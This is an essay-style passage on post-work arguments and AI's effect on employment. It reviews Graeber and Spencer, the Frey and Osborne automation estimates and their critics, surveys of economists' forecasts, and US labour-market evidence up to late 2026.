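The anthropologist David Graeber gave the movement its most famous phrase, the title of his book *Bullshit Jobs* (2018). The book describes jobs so pointless that even the people doing them cannot justify their existence, including those of some well-paid corporate lawyers. Graeber emphasised a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

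Half the workers in the same poll said their job did make one. In the European Working Conditions Survey of that year, only about one worker in twenty said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work. The questions differ, because a person can be useful to an employer and still doubt that the world benefits, but neither result supports the idea that most work is pointless.

Spencer also objects that pointless tasks are scattered through many jobs rather than confined to certain kinds of job. A nurse may spend an hour a day on forms nobody reads, but abolishing the job would also end the useful work. His argument that workers' own reports are unreliable is weaker. People may call a bad job meaningful only because the alternative is unemployment, but that would also make the surveys that count against Graeber less reliable.

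The post-work case does not depend on Graeber's claim that many jobs are pointless. A bus driver may know that her job is useful and still wish she could afford to do it only three days a week.

### The reply that people need work

Mainstream economists used to treat work as a burden that people accept for pay. Several prominent ones, including Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Acemoglu and Johnson, now argue that it is good for people. Acemoglu and Johnson call a basic income "defeatist" because it assumes that good jobs cannot be saved. They say people are more satisfied when they feel they are contributing, and that in studies people have given up considerable sums to keep working and avoid living on transfers. Acemoglu wrote in 2019 that a society in which a few people work and many stay at home "does not look enticing".

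This objection is serious against a world without jobs but weak against a shorter working week, because most of the evidence compares people who have a job with people who have none. It does not show that anyone needs forty hours of work a week rather than twenty. Keynes agreed that people need some work, and thought three hours a day would be enough. The society Acemoglu finds unattractive is also one in which the remaining work is badly shared.

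### Lighter work

In *Technology and work* (2023), Spencer argues that whether work is good or bad for people depends on how it is organised: how much they earn, whether they control what they do, and whether they can use and develop their skills. On this view, Brynjolfsson and McAfee defend too many bad jobs, while Srnicek and Williams give up too quickly on making jobs better. Spencer wants technology to make work both shorter and better, and calls the result lighter work.

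He takes the idea from Karl Marx and the Victorian designer and socialist William Morris. Marx wanted machines to shorten the work society needs and remove its drudgery, so that people could find fulfilment in the work that remained. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, mainly wanted more leisure, although he admired the worker-owned co-operatives of northern England and thought ownership gave workers dignity.

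Spencer's quarrel with the post-work writers is partly about what "work" means. If it means selling one's time under compulsion, then a carpenter with a basic income who makes furniture because she enjoys it is no longer working, and Srnicek and Williams can welcome her as readily as Spencer can. They differ in practice over what to do about jobs that will exist for decades. Spencer would put more effort into unions, labour law and workplace design, and he thinks enthusiasm for a basic income distracts from these.

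He proposes giving workers more control through seats on company boards, works councils on the German model, and help with credit and training for those who want to own their firms. His historical example is the Lucas Plan, which employees of the British company Lucas Aerospace drew up in the 1970s when they were threatened with layoffs. They proposed making socially useful products. The plan failed, partly because it put other goals ahead of profit. It shows that workers can have good ideas about what to make, but not that a firm run this way would prosper.

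Shortening the working week can conflict with improving the work itself. Suppose new machines raise output per hour by 20 per cent. A factory could then cut a 40-hour week to about 33 hours and produce as much as before. If it also slows the line and gives people more varied tasks, and this lowers output per hour by 10 per cent, the week can fall only to about 37 hours. Sometimes better jobs will also be more productive, and the two goals won't conflict. When they do, workers will have to choose, and Spencer's own history of the post-war unions suggests that they may choose higher pay over either.

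Post-work ideas had reached Labour Party policy seminars and the World Economic Forum by the time *A post-work economy of robots and machines is a bad Utopia* (2016) appeared. They had some influence on Labour under Jeremy Corbyn, but the party later returned to promoting work and growth, and Mason came to support Keir Starmer's government. In his 2026 article, Spencer admits that his proposals "lack the power to effect change", because those who benefit from present arrangements can block them. He finds some hope in organising by gig workers and in trials of a four-day week. He also recalls that free-market ideas spent years on the margins before governments took them up.

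That is a fair reason to keep developing an idea, but it is little help to someone who expects large job losses by 2030. Workers would need a good deal of power to win the reforms, and the reforms are supposed to give them that power.

### Drains, taxes and free time

If nobody had to work for a living, someone would still have to unblock drains and sit up with dying patients. Srnicek and Williams answer that people with a basic income would refuse such jobs until employers paid more for them or automated them. This is a good answer for drains but a less convincing one for care, which many people would not want to leave to a machine, and where higher wages mean higher bills for families or taxpayers. Srnicek took up the subject of care in a later book, *After Work*.

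Spencer would change who does unpleasant tasks as well as how much they pay. If twenty people shared a cleaner's forty-hour week, each would clean for two hours and nobody would spend a working life on it. The drawback is that some of the twenty may be surgeons, who would have less time for surgery. A shorter working week also does not reduce the large amount of housework and care that is unpaid.

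Paying for all this is harder. *What Will We Do in the Post-Work Utopia* (Pfannebecker and Smith, 2016) gives a figure of £3,692 a year for a British basic income, which is far too little to let anyone refuse a job. Paying £12,000 to each of about 50 million adults would cost £600 billion a year, roughly four-fifths of British government spending at the time, before any savings on other benefits. Higher taxes on the well-off would recover some of this. Full automation might make the sum affordable, but the money would then have to come from whoever owned the machines.

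This exposes a conflict between two of the four demands, basic income and full automation. A basic income strengthens workers by letting them refuse work, but refusal matters only while employers need them. Full automation would end that need and leave people in Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, living on payments they could do little to protect. Benanav, in *Automation and the future of work*, likewise thinks a basic income should not be the goal. Spencer wants shared ownership, which a post-work society would probably need before it automated the last jobs.

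Keynes himself felt "dread" about what people would do all day in an age of leisure. He thought the rich of his time, who already had such leisure, had mostly "failed disastrously" to use it well. Post-work writers usually reply that people will find their own pursuits once they have time and money, though a few, such as the philosopher John Danaher, have looked at the problem more closely.

Retired people are a better guide to life without a job than the idle rich of 1930, because there are millions of them and most were never wealthy. In British surveys from 2011 to 2015 that Crafts cites, average life satisfaction was about 7.8 out of 10 at ages 65 and 70, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. So a great many people can live contentedly without a job. But retired people have usually worked for most of their lives, their friends have stopped work too, and nobody expects them to earn.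 A 25-year-old who has never had a job would have none of these advantages unless not working had become normal at that age too.

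## How job-loss forecasts are made, and how they have fared

Researchers have tried two ways of estimating how much paid work machines will take over. Some score each occupation by how much of its work a machine could do. Others ask experts what they expect to happen to employment. The scores have had far more influence, mostly because of one estimate, that about 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation.

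### From 70 occupations to 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, wanted to know which American occupations computers could take over. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first read official descriptions of 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt confident about. They judged whether the best available equipment could do every task in each occupation, assuming it had plenty of data to learn from, and gave the occupation a 1 if it could and a 0 if it couldn't. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 occupations that got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants. Surgeons, plumbers and economists got a 0.

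To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations in their data, Frey and Osborne settled on three things that make a job hard to automate: handling objects in awkward surroundings, creativity, and dealing with people. They measured these using nine job characteristics from O*NET, a US government database that rates what each occupation demands. For the first obstacle, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces. They used originality and knowledge of fine arts for creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others for dealing with people.

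Each occupation was now a row of nine numbers, and 70 of the rows had a label. Frey and Osborne trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. In outline, it gives each occupation a value f, which is high if the nine numbers resemble those of the occupations labelled 1, and converts it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(–f))

The probability is 0.5 if f is 0, 0.88 if f is 2 and 0.12 if f is –2. Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability was at least 0.7 and low risk if below 0.3. They then added up US employment in each group in 2010 and found 47 per cent in high-risk occupations, 19 per cent in medium-risk ones and 33 per cent in low-risk ones.

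Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about nine times in ten. This shows that the researchers' judgements followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because the test only compares some of their labels with others.

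Coelli and Borland doubt several of the labels. The official task list for accountants and auditors includes interviewing staff, advising managers and designing accounting systems, which few people in 2013 would have called automatable. Assuming plenty of data also left out the work of collecting it, which is a large part of many skilled jobs. And the model gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that need more dexterity, although Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as an obstacle to automation.

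The label for accountants looks less strange now that AI can read documents and draft reports. Other parts of the model now look less accurate. Frey and Osborne gave writers about a 0.04 probability of automation and editors about 0.06, because they thought creative work would resist automation for decades. They expected computers to replace mainly people with low pay and little education, but generative AI is best at desk work done by educated people.

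The 47 per cent figure also depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk, a 0.7 probability of automation. Nothing in the method justifies choosing 0.7 over another value. Coelli and Borland recalculated the figure and found that 64 per cent of jobs are at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, but only 31 per cent with a cut-off of 0.9.

Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, without predicting whether employers would use them or counting any new jobs that might appear. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they wrote. They described the high-risk jobs only as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

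*The Future of Employment* estimates the probability that a machine could do each job, but it also suggests reading these probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-risk occupations likely to go "relatively soon". A probability of 0.9 expresses more confidence than 0.7 that a machine could do the job, but it gives no reason to think the job will go sooner. People who took the 47 per cent as a forecast of job losses misread it, though the paper's wording gave them some reason to.

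### Why another team got 9 per cent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, scored individual jobs instead of whole occupations, because two people with the same job title can do very different work. They used an international survey in which workers report their tasks, estimated how those tasks were related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation, and calculated a probability for each worker. They estimated that, on average, 9 per cent of jobs in 21 rich countries were automatable, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

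A hypothetical economy of 50 bookkeepers and 50 nurses shows how the figure can fall so far. Ten of the bookkeepers only enter numbers, while the other 40 also advise clients and chase late payments.

| | Workers | Probability by occupation | Probability by job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers who only enter figures | 10 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Bookkeepers who also deal with clients | 40 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
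| Nurses | 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average probability | | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Share of workers at 0.7 or above | | 50% | 10% |

Scoring by occupation puts all fifty bookkeepers above the cutoff, while scoring by job puts only ten above it and the other forty just below, at a probability of 0.67. The average probability is the same under both methods, and the forty are still at considerable risk.

*Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) found that the share of American jobs at high risk of automation fell from 38 to 9 per cent when the analysis moved from occupations to individual jobs and changed nothing else. Both figures use a cut-off of 70 per cent, as the think tank Policy Network points out. The 9 per cent figure is therefore fairly compared with 38 per cent, not 47.

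Coelli and Borland suspect that much of this fall has little to do with differences between people in the same occupation. The survey data group workers into only 39 broad occupations and cover a limited set of tasks, so they separate very risky work from fairly safe work less sharply than O*NET does. This lack of detail moves workers' estimated probabilities towards the middle. If the data did not distinguish bookkeepers from nurses at all, every worker in the table would score 0.41, and the share at high risk would be zero.

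The 9 per cent figure, like the 47 per cent figure, is therefore not a forecast. Arntz and colleagues were right that an occupation is too coarse a unit, but their lower figure is weak evidence that few people will lose their jobs.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Frey and Osborne did not predict employment. But if their scores were accurate and technology was an important influence on employment, high-scoring occupations should have grown more slowly than the rest. Coelli and Borland tested this on 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018.

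On their own, the scores predicted slower growth in the occupations rated most at risk. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew by about 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than in one with a probability of 0. But the scores explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations, and employment in the high-risk group as a whole still rose by about 7 per cent.

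Coelli and Borland then added an older way of sorting jobs, by whether the work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. The 6.6 points shrank to 2.7, which could easily be chance. Routine mental jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 per cent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 per cent. The 6.6 points shrank because the scores largely repeated this division. Frey and Osborne's high-risk group included 81 per cent of workers in routine mental jobs, against 12 per cent in non-routine mental jobs. Where the two methods disagreed, the scores could be badly wrong. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides as high risk, but the number of aides nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

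Five years is a short time to test an estimate that might apply to twenty. But Frey and Osborne had argued that the split between routine and non-routine work was no longer adequate because machine learning was moving beyond routine work, and up to 2018 their replacement performed no better than that split.

A later working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), compared employment in 2019 and 2024, a period that includes the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT. On average, employment fell by 3 per cent in high-risk occupations and by 6 per cent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 per cent in low-risk ones. The low-risk occupations did best, as Frey and Osborne's forecast implied, but the moderate-risk ones did worse than the high-risk ones.

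These averages cover only 70 occupations, a different set from the 70 that Frey and Osborne labelled. Researchers at Microsoft had listed the 40 occupations where AI was most useful and the 40 where it was least useful, and Broady and colleagues could match 70 of those 80 to a Frey and Osborne score. The sample therefore leaves out all the occupations in between and covers less than a tenth of American workers.

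The averages also seem to weight every occupation equally, so dredge operators, a tiny trade, count as much as customer service representatives, one of the largest occupations in the country. With only 36 high-risk, 18 moderate-risk and 16 low-risk occupations, one outlier can change a result. Employment of fashion and other models rose by 131 per cent, and without them the high-risk average would be about –6 per cent, the same as the moderate-risk average. Without prosthodontists, the dentists who fit false teeth, the low-risk average would fall from 8 to about 5 per cent.

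The pandemic also changed how much people travelled, ate out and worked from home during those five years, and Broady and colleagues do not claim to separate its effects from those of automation. The number of telemarketers and switchboard operators fell by about half, much as Frey and Osborne would have expected. But the number of forklift drivers and other industrial truck operators, whom they also rated as high risk, rose by 28 per cent.

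### Exposure scores

Since ChatGPT's release, researchers have mostly stopped estimating the probability that a machine could do a whole job and instead measure exposure, meaning how many of the job's tasks AI could do or speed up. For one widely used score, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues count a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A task counts half as much if halving the time would require extra software built on the model.

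Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for three of them, a model with extra software could do so for another four, and the other three would stay as they are. The occupation's exposure is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Employment also depends on demand, so this does not mean that half the workers will lose their jobs.

The Microsoft researchers instead used 200,000 conversations that Americans had with the company's Copilot assistant in 2024. They scored occupations by how much of each occupation's work people brought to Copilot and how successfully it helped. Writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service came near the top. Frey and Osborne had considered some of these jobs, such as writing, among the safest.

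High exposure had not led to fewer jobs by 2024. Broady and colleagues found that employment was about 4 per cent higher than in 2019 in the most exposed occupations and about 1 per cent lower in the least exposed. These figures are based on total employment, so larger occupations count for more. But employment in the most exposed group fell slightly in the final year, and the data end before AI agents came into wide use.

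Economists do not seem to treat exposure as a forecast either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of economists to predict which kinds of occupation would grow by 2030. The predictions were unrelated to Eloundou's exposure scores.

### Asking the economists

That question was a small part of a survey that Karger and colleagues ran between October 2025 and February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies or policy institutes, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Respondents spent about eight hours on the survey on average, and the researchers paid them.

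The survey separates two questions that arguments about AI usually run together. Respondents first gave the probability of three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted it:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
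- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Respondents then forecast employment, growth and other outcomes, both on their overall view of the future and assuming each scenario came true. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050.

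| | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Overall forecast | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share of output | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $91,864 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists do not expect mass unemployment. They expect many more people to be outside the labour force, workers to receive a smaller share of a larger economy, and the typical household to be somewhat richer. The AI specialists expect higher unemployment, at 8 per cent, but their median forecast for participation is 54 per cent, only one point below the economists'.

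Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour-force participation to AI. They calculated that share by comparing the table's rapid and slow scenarios; no survey respondent forecast it. Participation was 62 per cent in February 2026. It falls by 7 points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points in the slow one, where ageing and other trends presumably cause most of the decline. The 4.2-point difference is 60 per cent of the fall in the rapid scenario, and equals about 11 million of the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. The researchers rounded these figures down to "half" and 10 million.

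The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' 80 per cent range for participation in 2050 under the rapid scenario as 45.5 to 61 per cent. Participation would hardly change at the top of that range, while at the bottom more than half of adults would be neither working nor looking for work.

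Most of the economists Karger and colleagues approached did not take part, and those who did were younger and more often European than the group as a whole. The researchers gave more weight to under-represented respondents to correct for this, but the results changed little. Only two of the 69 came from the list of famous economists. The survey also showed historical data next to the questions, which may have drawn forecasts towards past figures.

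The 14 per cent figure may already be too low. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day, so in programming at least, the slow scenario has more or less arrived four years early. In February 2026 a separate expert panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

### What the experts disagree about

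The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people expect different futures for work because they expect different things of AI, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion.

Two invented pairs of economists illustrate their reasoning. The first pair agree that participation will be 55 per cent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59 per cent otherwise. One puts the chance of rapid progress at 7 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, a gap about as wide as the spread among the middle half of the real economists. Their overall forecasts are 58.7 and 58.2 per cent, half a point apart. The second pair agree about the chance of rapid progress, but one thinks displaced workers will find other jobs and the other thinks they will give up looking. If that puts their forecasts six points apart in each scenario,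 their overall forecasts are six points apart too.

Karger and colleagues split the variation in the economists' forecasts into three parts. For labour-force participation in 2050, about 60 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty, about 40 per cent from disagreement about what would happen at a given level of AI progress, and 0.2 per cent from disagreement about how likely rapid progress was. The pattern for economic growth was similar. In written comments, the economists gave reasons such as slow adoption, ageing, government policy and the time earlier technologies took to affect output.

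The calculation probably puts some disagreement about AI in the wrong category. It treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so it counts a dispute over which is more likely as a dispute about economic effects. Also, one person who assumes rapid progress may imagine capable robots, while another who assumes it may not. But a great deal of disagreement would have to be misclassified to close the gap between 40 per cent and 0.2 per cent.

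A more serious limit is that the survey mostly compares economists with one another, and few respondents hold views as extreme as those of some people in the AI industry. Someone who expects AI to go far beyond the rapid scenario within a few years may well disagree with a typical economist mainly about the technology. The result therefore applies best to the debate among economists. Better AI models will not settle that debate, because people who already agree about the models still disagree about what employers and workers will do.

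### What makes a forecast testable

Many forecasts of job loss cannot be proved wrong. Frey and Osborne's figure of 47 per cent, for example, has no firm date and covers jobs that machines could do, whether or not they ever do. A testable forecast has to specify several things that headlines usually omit.

A job-loss forecast should say whether the loss is gross or net. A gross figure counts the jobs that disappear, and a net figure subtracts them from the jobs that appear. The best case in the Made Smarter Review, for example, was a gross loss of 295,000 jobs but a net gain of 175,000. Both numbers matter because the people who lose the old jobs may not get the new ones, but anyone checking the forecast later needs to know which number it gave.

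A date is the simplest requirement for a forecast, and the one forecasters most often avoid. A 2013 forecast of "perhaps a decade or two" means any time from 2023 to 2033, or even later given the "perhaps". Amodei's unemployment forecast is much better in this respect because it runs to 2030.

The choice of measure matters because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the economists' rapid scenario, unemployment in 2050 is only one percentage point higher than in the slow scenario, but participation is more than four points lower. A forecast of mass unemployment would look wrong in the rapid scenario, even though millions of people would have left the labour force.

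Finally, the forecaster has to estimate what would have happened without the technology. In the rapid scenario, labour force participation is 55 per cent in 2050. Karger and colleagues used the slow scenario as their baseline, which made AI responsible for about 11 million people leaving the labour force. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, expects participation to be about 62.2 per cent in 2050. Measured against that projection, the rapid scenario is 7.2 points lower, or about 19 million people. The two estimates differ only because their baselines make different assumptions about ageing and other factors.

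A baseline matters even more when the predicted effect is small. Goldman Sachs expects unemployment to rise by half a percentage point, and an ordinary slowdown could easily hide a rise that small or be mistaken for it.

Forecasts that depend on a scenario can be tested only if that scenario occurs. If AI progress turns out to be moderate, nobody will learn whether participation would have fallen to 55 per cent with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts deciding which scenario had occurred, but its members could disagree.

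A testable version of the alarmed view might be that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a job will be at least three percentage points lower in January 2030 than in January 2025. This is a net figure with a date and an official measure, and the age range removes most of the effect of ageing and longer schooling. A recession could also cause such a fall, so before blaming AI one would also want evidence that employment fell further in the occupations and firms that use it most than in similar ones that don't.

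## What has happened to jobs so far

By December 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. But employers were hiring few people, and especially few young people for office jobs, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### Fewer jobs and lower unemployment

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent in the year to November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, as Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. Yet employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000.

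The two results come from separate surveys, one of employers, which counts people on the payroll, and one of households, which counts people working or looking for work. In the household survey, the number of unemployed fell by 200,000 in November, mainly because the labour force shrank by 178,000. The number of people in work rose by 22,000.

The same is true of the year as a whole. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million. Since the number of unemployed fell by 900,000, about 100,000 fewer people had a job. If the missing million had stayed in the labour force but not found work, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6 per cent. The payroll survey gives a more favourable picture. J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) reports that employers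 had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the year before November, so November's loss of 6,000 means little.

Lower immigration and ageing seem to be the main causes of the shrinking labour force, though people who lose their jobs to automation and give up looking would also shrink it. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas on how many jobs the economy must add each month to keep unemployment steady. This break-even number fell from about 250,000 in 2023 to around 10,000 in July 2025, and averaged slightly below zero for the rest of that year. The Dallas researchers linked the fall to lower immigration. In the second half of 2025, about 55,000 more unauthorised immigrants left the country each month than arrived. Other estimates for 2026 range from 20,000 to 50,000, still far below the 2023 level.

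If large numbers of people had given up looking for work, many of those outside the labour force would say they wanted a job. In August 2026, 5.7 million of them did, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That is only about 5 per cent of everyone outside the labour force, and 441,000 of the 5.7 million were discouraged workers.

Layoffs are unusually rare, but unemployed people are having trouble finding work. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million workers in September, about 1 per cent of all employees, and that in early November the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was the lowest on record. Yet in November, 28 per cent of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, which Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, calls the highest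 share outside a recession since 1950. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, and it is especially hard on people looking for a first job.

### Three studies that seem to disagree

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their study of payroll records. A month later, in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no sign of the damage to employment that readers of the payroll study might expect. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reviewed the evidence.

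| Study | Group | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* | Workers aged 22 to 25 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI | Workers of the same age in other occupations | By June 2026, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace since November 2022 |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026 | Older graduates, and young people without a degree | No significant rise in relative unemployment |
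| SIEPR | Workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations | Workers in the least exposed fifth | Unemployment up 0.77 points since 2022, against 0.85 points in the comparison group |

The payroll study uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

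Fairlie and Wu instead used the government's household survey. They chose June to August because new graduates enter the job market then, and their unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added almost two points to the rate, but it was still not significantly higher than in earlier summers.

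These results are compatible partly because young people can take other jobs. In 2022, about 57 per cent of the young workers in the payroll data were in the more exposed occupations, or 570 out of every 1,000. An 11 per cent fall in exposed jobs reduces the 570 to 507, and a 10 per cent rise in other jobs increases the remaining 430 to 473. There are then 63 fewer exposed jobs but only 20 fewer jobs in total. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a hospital counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, though she may be badly disappointed.

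The SIEPR comparison could miss the problem for a different reason. Government statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count toward any occupation's unemployment rate. The payroll study finds that employment of young people in exposed occupations is falling because firms are hiring fewer of them, not because more of them are leaving or losing their jobs. Many of the people affected would therefore be missing from SIEPR's figures for those occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 also make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a large change for them hardly moves an average for all ages.

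The true national effect may also be much smaller than 19 per cent. In ADP's payroll data, employment of young workers from 2022 to 2024 grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance. They differ most on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and some of the missing jobs may have moved to small firms outside the sample.

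Fairlie and Wu found "no significant rise", but their household survey covers few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate increase. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before. The most reasonable reading of the three studies is that entry-level hiring has weakened in some office occupations, while most of the young people affected have found something else to do.

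### Is AI the cause?

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates", but they have some good reasons to suspect AI. The employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them do tasks themselves. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

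Education is harder to account for because exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything else that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. For example, disrupted schooling during the pandemic might have made recent graduates less attractive to employers. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs reduces the difference to 9 points. In a second sample, the same adjustment reduces it from 19 points to 6, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is particularly good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach.

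The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the fall in hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and SIEPR cites two papers which found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between those two events. Early AI models could do little of a junior employee's work. Firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been cutting back.

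These explanations fit the first part of the decline better than the rest. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, and that advantage had disappeared by November 2022. If firms were only undoing the pandemic boom, the decline should have stopped then. But it continued into 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, also tend to have low exposure to AI.

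Remote work is another possible cause. Juniors learn less when their colleagues are at home, so firms that allow remote work may prefer experienced people. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is common. But in the payroll data, the gap between exposed and other occupations hardly changes after an adjustment for remote work. In a study of online professional profiles and job advertisements, the gap shrinks a lot after such an adjustment, and nobody has fully explained why the two results differ.

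Evidence from other countries is also mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in total employment. This resembles the American payroll results. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also less likely to be hired for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else was holding back hiring there.

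The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks for changes across the whole US workforce. Its first study, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. The study found a broadly stable labour market. The update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These findings are good evidence against large job losses, but a poor test of whether firms are hiring fewer juniors. If a law firm replaces two departing juniors with one experienced lawyer, it has fewer staff and fewer juniors, but occupation data still count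 everyone who remains as a lawyer.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Firms can shrink without laying anyone off by not replacing people who retire or resign. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups. The report estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

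The shortfall is about 4.5 per cent of the 33.4 million white-collar jobs expected from the old trend, but that trend might not have continued even without AI. The labour force is no longer growing as it did before the pandemic, so employers have fewer people to hire. This cannot fully explain the shortfall, because white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But AI is unlikely to have started the fall, since few firms were using it for serious work in April 2023. The researchers mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

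Surveys of firms also suggest that AI has had a small effect on jobs so far. SIEPR reports that only 5 per cent of firms in a Census Bureau survey said AI had affected their employment, and as many of those reported gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80 per cent of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. A large Danish study found that AI changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings.

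Another study that SIEPR cites found that employment at firms that bought AI grew by 10 per cent over the next two years. AI may not have created those jobs, because a firm that expects to grow has more reason, and more money, to buy new software.

### Pay and the labour share

AI could also hurt workers through their pay. Average hourly earnings in America rose by 3.0 per cent in the year to November 2026, while prices rose by about 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less. The official measure of the labour share was 1.6 per cent lower in the third quarter than a year earlier.

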